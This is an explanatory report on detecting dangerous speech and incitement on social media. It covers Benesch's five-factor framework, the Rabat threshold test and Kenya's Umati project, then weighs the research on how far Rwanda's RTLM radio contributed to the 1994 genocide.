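# Detecting incitement and dangerous speech on social media in conflict-prone countries: methods, uses and limits

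## What counts as dangerous speech, and who looks for it

Monitoring for dangerous speech means searching public messages, now mostly on social media, for those that could help cause violence between groups. Civil society organisations, UN bodies, governments and social media companies all do it, most intensively around elections and during crises, in countries with recent ethnic or religious killings. Kenya was an early site for this work. The disputed result of its December 2007 presidential election was followed by a wave of attacks between ethnic communities. More than 1,000 people died and half a million lost their homes, according to Susan Benesch (2014), in *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections*, and many Kenyans thought that months of inflammatory talk on the radio, in text messages and online had helped to cause the violence. Before the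 next presidential election, in March 2013, the Nairobi technology centre iHub and the software non-profit Ushahidi started Umati (Kiswahili for "crowd"), whose staff searched Kenyan blogs, Facebook pages and Twitter timelines for such talk. iHub, in *Umati* (2013), called it the first project of its kind.

People easily confuse whether a person or a program can recognise a dangerous post with whether recognising it helps to prevent violence. A tool could recognise such posts well and still prevent no violence, because nobody acts on what it finds or because the action is ineffective.

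### Hate speech, dangerous speech, incitement

Hate speech is the widest of the terms in use and the hardest to pin down. Most definitions cover speech that denigrates people because of something they share, such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They disagree on which traits count, and on whether the speaker must feel hatred, spread it or merely make someone feel hated. One comment that Umati's staff collected described the members of a Kenyan community as "useless cowards who will never develop". That is hate speech on most definitions. The monitors nevertheless placed it in the mildest of their three categories, since it urged nobody to do anything and had, in their view, very little potential to spark violence. (They added that the same insult, repeated by influential people to a more vulnerable crowd, could become extremely dangerous.)

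The term "dangerous speech" was coined by Susan Benesch, who teaches at American University in Washington and founded the Dangerous Speech Project. Her research group defines it as any form of expression that can raise the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. The word "condone" matters because in most episodes of mass violence a few people attack while many more look on and approve. The word "risk" matters because researchers can almost never show that a given message caused a given killing. Dangerous speech does not have to be hateful. In 2012, rumours that Rohingya Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman set off riots in Myanmar. Such a rumour can pass for a plain report of a crime and still frighten people into violence.

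Incitement is a matter for the law. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN human rights office's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (OHCHR, 2022) takes "advocacy" to require an intention to promote hatred publicly, and "incitement" to mean statements that create an imminent risk for the people they target. One of Umati's examples is a post that assigned tasks in case violence broke out again after the vote. One named community would "take care" of its neighbours along a provincial border, and another would do the same in Nairobi. The wording could hardly come closer to incitement, but whether its author committed a crime would still depend on whether he meant it and whether anyone was likely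 to follow. UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* notes that direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime under both the Genocide Convention and the statute of the International Criminal Court.

The same post can be hate speech, dangerous speech and incitement. Hate speech is defined by its attack on a group, dangerous speech by its likely effect on an audience, and incitement by a legal test. No country's penal code contains an offence called dangerous speech, and Benesch's group does not want one.

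### Five factors and a few telltale signs

"You can't make a list of words that count as dangerous speech," Benesch said in an interview with Angwin (2023), *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech*. The same sentence can be a joke in one town and dangerous in another, so she asks about five things: the speaker, the audience, the message, its social and historical context, and how it spreads.

Speech is more dangerous when the audience follows the speaker, who may hold office, command troops, preach or play football. On a messaging service, the influential speaker may be a cousin. An audience is susceptible when it is afraid, has a grievance or has heard the same thing many times. Content is inflammatory when its readers would take it as a reason for violence, even if that is not its literal meaning. Earlier killings between the same groups, competition for land and laws that treat one group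 as inferior all make the context more dangerous. A radio station has more influence if it is a district's only source of news than if it is one of many. A message may also have more influence in the audience's mother tongue. Several Kenyans independently told Benesch that they heard messages in English or Kiswahili with their heads, and messages in their mother tongue with their hearts.

*Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide*, the Dangerous Speech Project's handbook, treats only two of the factors as essential, inflammatory content and a susceptible audience, so an anonymous leaflet can qualify. Messages fall along a scale of danger, and each one shifts what the next can achieve. A witness before the UN tribunal for Rwanda said that RTLM, the station that broadcast against the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide, had in effect spread petrol through the country "little by little".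 The framework is for judging the individual messages in such a build-up. The group calls the result an educated guess, and iHub conceded that nobody can usually measure the effect of speech on an audience, even afterwards.

Benesch looks in the message itself for "hallmarks", rhetorical patterns that she found repeatedly in speech that preceded mass violence in Germany, Rwanda, Côte d'Ivoire and Kenya. Umati used three of them. The first is comparing people with animals, insects or vermin, which makes killing them seem acceptable. Hutu extremists did this when they called Tutsi "inyenzi", or cockroaches. The second is claiming that the other group is about to attack, which makes violence against it seem like necessary self-defence. Scholars call this "accusation in a mirror", after a propaganda manual found in Rwanda whose anonymous author advised accusing the enemy of the terror one was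 planning. In November 1992, seventeen months before the genocide, the propagandist Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience that its enemies "only want to exterminate us". The third is suggesting that outsiders are spoiling the group's purity or integrity. During the Kenyan violence of 2007–08, some Kalenjin called their Kikuyu neighbours "madoadoa", or spots, that had to be removed.

A hallmark is a reason to look more closely at a message, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to make the message dangerous. iHub gives the example of a mother who tells her daughter to stop seeing a boy from another community and calls him by the name of an animal. The insult is a textbook hallmark, but the daughter is not going to attack anyone. Umati, however, placed a post in its most dangerous category that told a community, in Swahili, to start moving out, although the post didn't mention vermin, a looming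 attack or a stain.

The list has also kept changing. *Countering Dangerous Speech*, an early working paper by Benesch, added describing the target group as foreign. The group's later handbook included claims of attacks on women and girls, and accusations of disloyalty against members of one's own side. Benesch (2023), in *Dangerous Speech*, removed disloyalty and added coded language. The handbook also reports that every example of dangerous speech its writers had found contained at least one hallmark, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they drew the list from speech that came before violence. How useful a hallmark is as a warning depends on how often the same rhetoric appears where no violence follows.

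### Why the lawyers ask about intent and Benesch does not

A video that spread through India on WhatsApp in 2017 seemed to show a child being snatched off the street. A Pakistani charity had staged the scene to warn parents about abduction, and the original ended with the child's safe return. Somebody cut the ending and the charity's name, and the new version was used to accuse people in India of kidnapping children. Frightened people passed it on in good faith. Mobs killed 33 people between January 2017 and July 2018, as such rumours circulated.

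The charity meant well, and so did many of those who forwarded the clip. A test based on intent would have let it through. Benesch's five factors leave intent out mainly because she defines dangerous speech by the harm a message can do to others, and people who mean no harm can spread that harm just as well. Intent is also hard to establish, especially online, where the author may be unknown. iHub added that intent must always be considered in defining a crime or building a case for prosecution, but that Umati aimed to prevent violence, and hoped to do so by mobilising civil society rather than the police.

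Courts are in the opposite position, because they punish people. The standard most often compared with Benesch's is the Rabat Plan of Action, which grew out of workshops that OHCHR held in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011. Experts adopted it in Rabat, Morocco, on 5 October 2012. The text appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). It is guidance on how to apply Article 20, not a treaty. Its threshold test has six parts: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood. Negligence and recklessness are not enough to establish intent, and neither is merely passing material on. Extent covers the reach and frequency of the message and whether its audience had the means to act on it. Likelihood can be established even if no violence followed, but a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would have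 succeeded, by a fairly direct route.

| Factor | Benesch's framework | Rabat threshold test | Does the post itself show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Influence over the audience | Standing with the audience | In part: a name and a follower count, but not authority offline |
| Audience | Fears, grievances, earlier exposure | No separate heading; enters through speaker and extent | No |
| Content | How inflammatory it is; hallmarks | How provocative and direct it is; form and style | Yes when the wording is plain, no when it is coded |
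| Context | Past violence, rivalry over resources | Social and political setting at the time | No |
| Means of spreading | Influence of the medium; language | Extent: reach, frequency, size of audience | In part: language, platform, number of shares |
| Intent | Left out | Required | Seldom |
| Likelihood of harm | The overall judgement that the other factors feed | A separate requirement | No |

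The two tests also have different thresholds. Under the one-pager's interpretation of the Rabat Plan, a statement must meet all six parts of the test to be a crime, whereas two of Benesch's five factors can be enough for speech to count as dangerous. The Rabat test would therefore be too strict for monitors, who would have had to ignore the kidnapping video, and Benesch's factors would be too broad for prosecutors, who could charge everyone who forwarded it. National laws do not always follow the Rabat test. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Act of 2008 covers threatening, abusive or insulting words that are intended to stir up ethnic hatred, and also words that are likely to do so in the circumstances, whatever the intent.

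### What a post does not show

The last column of the table shows the central difficulty in using software for this work. Of the factors in the two tests, only content can be read directly from the text, and sometimes not even that can. Before Kenya's 2007 election, Kalenjin politicians described Kikuyu settlers to rural audiences as "grass" to cut and "roots" to pull out. In South Sudan, the name of the mobile phone company MTN, which a stranger would read as advertising, became a slur against the Dinka because the company's slogan, "Everywhere you go", fitted the accusation that Dinka had invaded other people's land.

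Even people with the right background disagree about what is dangerous, and the text alone cannot always settle the question. One of Umati's coders marked the sentence "I hate Raila" as dangerous. Raila Odinga was a leading presidential candidate, and Benesch objected that hatred of one politician is neither hate speech nor dangerous speech. The coder answered that in Kenya, at that time, anyone who said it was also saying that they hated the Luo, Odinga's ethnic group.

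Some of the context missing from a post's text is in the data around it: who wrote it, how many people follow that account, how often others shared it, and what they replied. Benesch thinks platforms neglect the replies in particular. When Donald Trump invited supporters to a rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, his promise that it would be "wild" was ambiguous, but many followers told one another that he wanted them to come armed. There can also be evidence of intent outside the text. *Intermediate*, a Council of Europe training guide on analysing intent, points to the speaker's past conduct towards the group, the choice of audience and the reaction afterwards. Other context, such as the fear in a district and the memory of its last massacre, is harder to find, and someone has to supply it. Benesch wrote in 2023 that software could not detect or evaluate context, though it might learn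 to spot patterns in dangerous speech. A language model, a large neural network that judges text from written instructions, can be given a briefing on the country along with the post, but a person still has to know what to include.

### From collection to action

Most monitoring projects collect posts, filter them, judge those that remain and act on the results. To collect posts, a project chooses where to look, then has people read selected pages or a program download posts in bulk. Filtering reduces the posts to a number that people can read. A lexicon filters by matching words on a list, a classifier by comparing posts with labelled examples, and in a small project readers filter by eye. Posts that get through are flagged, or marked for a decision by a person or an automatic rule. Whoever judges a post must also weigh the missing factors, which according to the handbook requires extensive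 knowledge of the language, culture and social conditions, or advisers who have it. Umati's monitors rated the speaker's influence and how inflammatory the message was on short numerical scales. Early mistakes are hard to repair because a project can't judge posts it never collected.

The response to a flagged post depends on who flagged it. Civil society groups often understand local speech best but have the least power to act on it. Umati, for example, could not delete posts or arrest anyone. It sent the worst examples, and any calls for help, to Uchaguzi, a platform where Kenyans reported election incidents. It used the rest for public education, with flyers and community meetings on how leaders use such language to manipulate people. This education aimed to change how audiences respond to such speech rather than to act against the speakers.

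UN bodies can speak where local groups might not dare to. The High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote in the 2013 report that she had publicly condemned displays of hatred and urged religious and political leaders to restore calm. Her office also advises governments on their laws. UN tribunals punish incitement late, if at all. The tribunal for Rwanda convicted two RTLM executives and a newspaper editor in 2003, nine years after the genocide.

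States can prosecute, censor, jam a radio signal or cut off the internet. The Rabat Plan would have them use criminal penalties only as a last resort and consider civil and administrative remedies, including a right of reply. It also recognises that some speech deserves concern but no legal sanction. Benesch is even warier of state action, because the state is sometimes the source of the speech, governments have used incitement laws against their opponents, and banned videos tend to reappear on other sites. She does not reject punishment altogether, and grants that a prosecution can send a useful signal even when the words keep circulating.

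Platforms have the widest choice of responses because they control where posts appear. They can remove a post, show it to fewer people, slow its spread, or ask the writer to reconsider before posting. After the killings in India, WhatsApp limited the number of chats to which a user could forward a message to twenty in general and five in India. People outside the companies largely don't know which measures work best, because the companies rarely run controlled comparisons and keep almost all their research secret. The evidence on other prevention efforts is no clearer. Kenya's 2013 election was largely peaceful, but Benesch, who had helped design several of the prevention efforts there, concluded that nobody could accurately measure what each had contributed.

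### Words for being right and wrong

Recognition is easier to measure than prevention, and the studies that measure it share a small vocabulary.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are of the kind sought. When it is low, the people who check the flags spend most of their day on harmless posts, which quickly strains a team of five.

Recall is the share of all the posts being sought that the method flags. Low recall means that it misses a large share of the dangerous posts. Recall is the harder figure to obtain, because someone has to check the unflagged posts to find what the method missed.

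A false positive is a harmless post that the method flags by mistake, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless posts that are flagged. The consequences depend on who acts on the flag. A civil society group wastes a minute, a platform may delete the post, and the police may arrest the writer.

The base rate is the share of all posts that are of the kind being sought. Calls to violence are rare even in a bad month, and harmless posts are so numerous that a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. A tool that is precise on a test set where half the examples are hateful can therefore be wrong about most of the posts it flags in ordinary traffic.

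## Rwandan radio in 1994: broadcasts and killing

Measures of accuracy cannot show whether inflammatory speech leads to killing. Scholars have examined this link most closely in the case of the Rwandan radio station RTLM. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within days Hutu extremists had taken over the government, and soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians were killing the Tutsi, who made up about a tenth of the population. At least 500,000 Tutsi died before a Tutsi-led rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), defeated the government in July. RTLM stayed on the air almost to the end. Scholars agree that its broadcasts were vicious but disagree about how much of the killing would have happened without them.

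### The station and its announcers

Hutu hardliners with friends in government founded RTLM, which went on air in July 1993, a month before the government signed a peace agreement with the RPF. One founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, was a historian and former head of the state information office who wrote editorials and gave journalists scripts to read. Another, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, was a lawyer and a director in the foreign ministry. The station was officially private, but it shared staff and equipment with the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, and after 6 April it in effect broadcast for the new government. Most Rwandans got their news only from the radio, since newspapers rarely reached the countryside and many people there could not read.

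*Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004) draws on three months of interviews with Rwandans who had listened to RTLM. They remembered it as livelier than Radio Rwanda and quicker with the news. One woman recalled that on the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM explained what was going on. RTLM's announcers became celebrities. One of them, Noël Hitimana, had for years greeted villages and individual farmers by name on Radio Rwanda as they set out for the fields at dawn, and people felt honoured when he mentioned them. At RTLM he kept the habit and used it to threaten people. A few days before the genocide he "saluted" Joseph Mudatsikira, an opposition journalist, and told him that if he died it would not be like a sheep, because people had spoken of him. Mudatsikira died within days of the broadcast.

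Once the killing began, announcers named places where Tutsi could still be found. They called killing "work" and machetes "tools", words that recalled the compulsory communal labour of earlier years. A survivor told Li that local men, sometimes a hundred at a time, listened together outdoors "to know what to do" and planned the next day's searches around what they heard.

The station broadcast more than open calls to kill. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) reports in *Propaganda and Conflict* that the most common inflammatory statements on the tapes analysed by the researcher Mary Kimani were reports of RPF atrocities, allegations that Tutsi in the region were involved in the war or in a conspiracy, and warnings that the RPF wanted power over the Hutu. Broadcasts after the takeover also made clear to listeners that the government would not protect Tutsi or punish those who killed them, and that Hutu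 who refused to join in might count as accomplices of the enemy.

### The Media Case

In December 2003 the UN tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) convicted Nahimana, Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze, the editor of the extremist newspaper *Kangura*, of genocide, conspiracy, incitement and crimes against humanity. All three appealed, and in November 2007 the appeal judges overturned much of the trial judgement. ICTR's *The Appeals Chamber Reduces Sentences* lists the results.

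| Defendant | Sentence in 2003 | Sentence in 2007 | Main convictions that stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Life | 30 years | Incitement to genocide and persecution, for failing to prevent or punish what RTLM staff broadcast |
| Barayagwiza | 35 years | 32 years | Genocide, extermination and persecution; he had supervised militia roadblocks and distributed weapons |
| Ngeze | Life | 35 years | Incitement through *Kangura* in 1994; aiding genocide and extermination |

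The appeal judges upheld findings that broadcasts after 6 April 1994 directly incited genocide and contributed significantly to murders, according to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007). They decided that none of the programmes from January to March 1994 discussed in the trial judgement directly incited genocide, and that the evidence did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that broadcasts before 6 April contributed significantly to murders. The tribunal could not convict anyone for conduct before 1994, so programmes from before that year could serve only as background.

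The judges found no evidence that Nahimana, one of RTLM's two founders, had played an active part in the broadcasts after 6 April that instigated killing, and they quashed his genocide conviction. They upheld his conviction for incitement because he could have stopped or punished his staff and did not. Barayagwiza, the other founder, had been the station's second-in-command before 6 April, but the evidence did not establish that he still controlled the journalists afterwards. The judges therefore quashed his convictions for incitement and for genocide through RTLM, but he stayed in prison for his role in roadblocks.

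Under the appeal judgement, incitement to genocide is a crime even if no killing follows, and the speaker commits it as soon as the words are broadcast. Hate speech that does not directly call for genocide is not enough, but the call need not be explicit. Judges may consider what ambiguous words meant to their audience at the time, and may treat the fact that a genocide took place as one sign that listeners understood the words as a call to commit it. Someone monitoring the station in March 1994 did not have that evidence, because the genocide had not yet begun.

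### Hills, reception and prosecutions

A court can decide that broadcasts contributed to murder without saying how much. Measuring the contribution is hard because RTLM's owners presumably put their transmitters where they expected a receptive audience, so comparing places with and without the signal would mix the effect of the radio with whatever made those places receptive. Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist then at Harvard, addressed this problem by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. Two villages in the same district, equally far from a transmitter, can differ in reception because a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. The ridge's position has no obvious connection with how willing the villagers were to kill.

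He obtained the technical details of the two transmitters, one of 1,000 watts on Mount Muhe in the north-west and one of 100 watts in the capital, Kigali. He used broadcast-planning software to predict whether a normal receiver would pick up RTLM in each 90-metre square of the country, then calculated the share of each village's area with a usable signal, which averaged 18.5 percent. He measured participation by the number of people in each village whom gacaca courts, the community courts that Rwanda set up in 2001, had prosecuted for violence. About 77,000 people faced charges in a category for organisers, leaders and militia members, which he called militia violence, and about 433,000 in a category for ordinary citizens, which he called individual violence. Because of gaps in the records, his data covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

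His main equation has this form:

log(people prosecuted) = β × radio coverage + village controls + commune effect + error

The coefficient β is the effect of interest. He included a separate term for each commune, the administrative unit above the village, so he compared villages only with others in the same commune. The controls hold constant the village's distance to the transmitter, its altitude and how hilly it is, which leaves mainly the variation in reception due to hills between the village and the transmitter. He found that this remaining variation was not correlated with population, density, or distance to roads, towns and the border.

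Full radio coverage was associated with 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than no coverage. Full coverage was rare, so a more realistic comparison is a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, a typical difference between villages of about 22 percentage points. That increase was associated with 12 to 13 percent more prosecutions overall, 13 to 14 percent more for militia violence and 10 to 11 percent more for individual violence. The uncertainty is large. With the fullest set of controls, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of full coverage on total prosecutions runs from about 2 percent to about 157 percent.

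Prosecutions measure killing only indirectly, and witnesses may have come forward more readily in some villages than in others. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore used a household survey from 1999 and 2000, in which women reported how many of their children had died. Child deaths were higher where RTLM coverage was better, but only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide. The difference was mainly in deaths of sons, whom the killers had targeted more than daughters.

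Yanagizawa-Drott also ran a placebo test with Radio Rwanda, which had much wider coverage. If radio in general had drawn people into the violence, or if postwar broadcasts had encouraged witnesses to testify, areas with better Radio Rwanda reception should also have had more prosecutions. Radio Rwanda had no significant effect, and the RTLM effect remained when he included both stations in the equation. How strongly the test supports the claim that content mattered depends on how different the two stations were. Yanagizawa-Drott describes Radio Rwanda as much less extreme and largely inactive in the opening weeks. *Studying "Radio Machete"* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019) reports that its moderates gradually left and that the two stations aired similarly extremist content once the genocide began. If this is right, the test is weaker evidence that content mattered. It is still evidence against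 the possibility that postwar broadcasts encouraged witnesses to testify, because Radio Rwanda was the only station operating in the country in the years after the war.

RTLM also affected violence in villages that could not hear it. Militia violence was higher where more people within ten kilometres had reception, but coverage farther away made no difference. A typical difference in neighbours' coverage was associated with about 48 percent more militia prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover for individual violence. Errors in his reception map could create an apparent spillover, because a village's coverage can be partly predicted from its neighbours', but he calculated that they could account for only a small part of the militia result.

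Yanagizawa-Drott used the equations to estimate how many people would have been prosecuted if no village had had radio coverage. By this estimate, coverage accounted for about 51,000 people, or 10 percent of all participants. That includes about 22,000 people in militia violence (29 percent of the militia total), 6,000 through direct effects and 16,000 through spillovers. It also includes about 28,000 in individual violence (6.5 percent of the individual total). More than half of the 51,000 comes from the estimate for individual violence, which is statistically weaker. The simulated totals had a standard deviation of about 21,000, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 9,000 to 93,000 people. He converted the figure into about 50,000 deaths by assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he called speculative.

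### Reception and listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is undermined by the difference between where people could receive the broadcasts and where they listened to them. Danning works for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech group with an interest in the answer, but he used data and code that Yanagizawa-Drott gave him.

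In half of the villages the signal covered a tenth of the area or less, but a larger share of the people may have heard the broadcasts. Studies in Zambia and Kenya describe farmers carrying radios to the fields, neighbours gathering around a visitor's set, and radios playing in bars, minibuses and markets. Rwandans gave similar accounts. Much of the country's farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Li heard about a militiaman who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio against his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. People in his village may have been well informed even if reception there was poor.

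Danning also notes that 34 percent of households owned a radio while under 20 percent of people had RTLM reception. This is his weakest point, because the ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed, and people had bought those sets to listen to other stations.

Even if Danning is right about listening habits, the estimate could be too low. If people in villages with a poor signal walked uphill to hear RTLM, villages differed less in listening than in reception, and comparing them would understate the station's effect. Danning's objection would justify a lower estimate only if the errors in measuring exposure were related to violence for some other reason. He suggests that terrain may have influenced both the predicted signal and where families chose to live, but he does not show that it did.

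Danning's statistical test is more damaging. He argues that if RTLM coverage mattered, knowing it should help to predict where people killed. He fitted the model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, repeating this with many random divisions of the data, with and without the reception variable. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more total violence 64.4 percent of the time with reception and 64.5 percent without it. For militia violence, the figure was 63.7 percent in both cases.

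Knowing where RTLM could be received should help a little in predicting violence. But prosecutions differed enormously between villages for other reasons, so a cause that raises participation by an eighth is easy to miss. Yanagizawa-Drott's own tables already showed this, since his model explained 65 percent of the variation in prosecutions both before and after he added RTLM coverage. A small effect can be real and still be useless for forecasting, as Danning partly concedes when he separates prediction from causation. Danning's result rules out a large effect of reception on the pattern of violence more convincingly than it rules out a small one.

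Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who analysed the same data by commune and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. But she compared communes with one another, and Yanagizawa-Drott had deliberately discarded those comparisons because communes differ in many other ways. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, written for his employer, FIRE, Danning accepts that RTLM helped people who were already killing by telling them where to find victims and reading out the number plates of fleeing cars. He doubts that it made ordinary people hate and kill neighbours whom they would otherwise have left alone.

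### What the killers said

The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a similar view in a different way. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, had called radio there "akin to the voice of God", and a common nickname for RTLM was "radio machete". Straus tested such claims in his 2007 article *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, asking whether RTLM explained when the violence started and why ordinary men joined in. He condensed the article for a workshop at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum as *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*.

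The genocide reached almost all of Rwanda, while RTLM's signal apparently covered less of the country. Straus had no reliable map of the signal, so he drew four possible ones, assuming that it covered the whole country, Kigali and its surroundings, the area a radio technician described to the tribunal, or Kigali plus the lower and flatter regions. He compared each map with the dates on which violence began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes, and none matched well. If the whole country had heard the call at once, the killing should have begun everywhere at once, but in some regions it took two weeks or longer to start. The map based on the technician's description matched best, since violence began early in most of the area it covered, but violence also began early in many places outside that area.

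Later evidence has weakened Straus's argument about radio coverage more than any other part of his case. The technician had said that the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the one in Kigali, but according to specifications that Yanagizawa-Drott later obtained, it was ten times stronger. Straus's fourth map assumed that mountainous areas had poor reception, and he treated early violence in the mountainous north-west as evidence against the radio hypothesis. The stronger transmitter was in that region. Danning mentions an earlier study by Nyseth Brehm, which found that violence began sooner in communes with better coverage. None of this proves that radio started the violence, because the north-west was also a political base of the Hutu extremists, who may have needed no prompting.

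Straus also looked for broadcasts that preceded particular attacks. The trial judgement listed about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed, nearly all in or near Kigali. He argued that even twenty times as many such cases would account for a tiny share of the killing.

His most direct evidence came from a 2002 survey of 210 perpetrators who had confessed and been sentenced, drawn at random from 15 prisons across the country. He asked whether the radio had led them to take part in the attacks, and about 85 percent of the 176 who answered said no. When he asked for their most important reason, nobody named the radio. Respondents cited threats from other Hutu, obedience, fear of the RPF, revenge, and the chance to loot or gain land. Typically, local leaders and violent young men formed a core group that recruited the rest face to face in homes, bars and markets.

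Prisoners may lie, as Straus acknowledges, and people are not always good judges of what influenced them. But the answers show a pattern that would not have appeared if all the prisoners had simply denied being influenced. The minority who said that the radio had incited them had committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led attacks. Some of them may have tuned in because they already held extremist views, so Straus would not say whether the listening or the views came first. Yanagizawa (2009), an early draft of the reception study, opens with one of Straus's interviewees, who believed that people would not have gone on the attacks if the radio had not told them who the enemy was. Straus himself concluded that RTLM had a marginal but real effect by encouraging some hardliners, helping elites to coordinate, and signalling to everyone else who was in charge.

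### Whether the two studies conflict

The claims of Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott are largely compatible, although readers often treat Straus as the sceptic and Yanagizawa-Drott as having proved that hate radio kills. Straus argued that RTLM was not the primary cause of the genocide, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 10 percent of participation to it. He also cites Straus's interviews in support of his account. Danning, who doubts the 10 percent estimate, grants that it is not entirely inconsistent with the earlier research.

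The spillovers fit the interviews especially well. If a militia leader heard RTLM, decided to act and recruited men in a village with no signal, those recruits would truthfully tell an interviewer that the radio had not led them to take part. Straus would record face-to-face mobilisation, while Yanagizawa-Drott would count the same men among the 16,000. A survey of participants will therefore miss some of the station's influence. Straus's 15 percent and Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent measure different things, so the closeness of the two figures is not meaningful.

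The argument from timing weakens the estimate less than it first appears to. RTLM had been on the air for nine months when the genocide began, and villages with good reception could presumably hear it throughout. A comparison between villages therefore includes any effect of the broadcasts before April and cannot separate it from the effect of those during the genocide. Straus studied only the genocide itself and said he was not examining how earlier broadcasts might have affected people's attitudes.

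Straus's description of RTLM's effect as "marginal" is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 29 percent of militia violence, since militias probably did most of the killing. If that estimate is right, RTLM mattered more than Straus allowed, although through a small number of organised men. Readers who find the statistical evidence too thin can keep Straus's description and leave the size of the effect open. The evidence that RTLM had some effect on militias is stronger than the evidence that it turned large numbers of ordinary farmers into killers.

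### The surviving transcripts

Scholars depend on tapes to learn what RTLM's listeners heard, and the record is poor. Straus worked with 34 transcripts, the only translated ones he could get, which amounted to 973 pages and about 2,070 minutes of airtime. RTLM broadcast on 361 days, so he had an average of less than six minutes for each day. Nine of the transcripts came from before the genocide and four from its first month, which he called the "high genocide" because most of the killing took place then. Ten came from between 8 May and early July, and eleven had no date.

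Straus counted five indicators of inflammatory talk: calls to be vigilant, calls to fight or kill, calls to defend the nation or oneself, the word "exterminate", and the word "inyenzi". Hateful messages appeared in the first month but were not overwhelmingly frequent, and they became more frequent and more virulent later. Most of the broadcasts that the trial judges quoted also dated from 13 May onwards, and Kimani thought that the station grew more extreme as the government lost ground to the rebels. By mid-May most of the Tutsi civilian victims were already dead, so the worst surviving broadcasts cannot have caused most of the killing. Straus considered them weak evidence that radio drove it.

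Four transcripts are thin evidence for any claim about April 1994, and Straus allowed that more virulent programmes might have aired that month and left no recording. Richards and colleagues reviewed nine studies of the broadcasts and found that his sample was not unusual. Most scholars had used whatever tapes were available, several did not say how many, and three archives held overlapping sets under different numbers. After comparing the archives file by file, the reviewers counted 365 transcripts in Kinyarwanda, the language of nearly all the broadcasts, and could find no online translation for 223 of them. Only one of the nine studies had used the Kinyarwanda texts systematically.

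Translation distorts the record of the broadcasts. Some English and French files are only excerpts, which translators prepared for the tribunal because they were especially damning, and in places a translator skipped passages as "not important". A count of hateful words in such files will be too high. In other files it will be too low, because the verb *gukora*, "to work", sometimes meant "to kill", and a count of "kill" in a literal translation misses it. The 93 English and French transcripts in the largest archive name 18 translators, some of whom handled only the early tapes and others only the late ones, so a change in vocabulary over time could reflect a change of translator. Even *inyenzi*, which most translators left untranslated, appears as "cockroach" in at least three English transcripts, and its meaning shifted during the period.

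Four of the nine studies relied mainly on counting single words or classifying broadcasts by number. Scholars who counted words rarely checked whether their word lists captured what they were meant to capture. Richards and colleagues recommend using several independent coders, publishing the rules for classifying a broadcast, and adopting newer statistical methods that take account of the words around a term. They do not claim that better methods would overturn the existing findings.

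### What a monitor could have caught

Someone monitoring the radio with a word list in 1994 would have faced the same difficulties as these scholars, but while the programmes were on air. On the surviving tapes, the number of explicit terms rises after most of the victims were dead. A monitor who applied the tribunal's standard for incitement would also have had little to report before 6 April, because the appeal judges found no direct incitement in the earlier programmes they examined. The warnings available in time took other forms, such as a disc jockey's greeting to a journalist, stories of rebel atrocities, and talk of finishing the "revolution" of 1959, when Hutu had ended Tutsi rule. A monitor had to know the announcer, the history and the audience to see the danger in these.

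It is also unclear which part of RTLM's output did the harm. Yanagizawa-Drott describes two routes to violence. Dehumanising language may have made people more willing to kill, which is why monitors look for the hallmarks. Or listeners may have concluded from the broadcasts that the new rulers wanted Tutsi dead, that looters would go unpunished, and that a Hutu who refused to take part was in danger himself. His data cannot separate the two. Several of Straus's findings favour the second, since many of his interviewees said that they had obeyed the authorities, and those who credited the radio with an effect said that it conveyed what the authorities wanted. If so, an official's bland statement that the police will not intervene may be more dangerous than repeated insults, and monitors who search only for insults will miss it.

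Some audiences are less open to such messages than others. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM had less effect where more Hutu had been to primary school, and that the effect fell by about half for each six-percentage-point increase in their share. The station also had less effect on individual violence where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population. He warns against generalising from one historical case. RTLM was a single popular station backed by a government and armed militias, unlike a stray post or a forwarded message.

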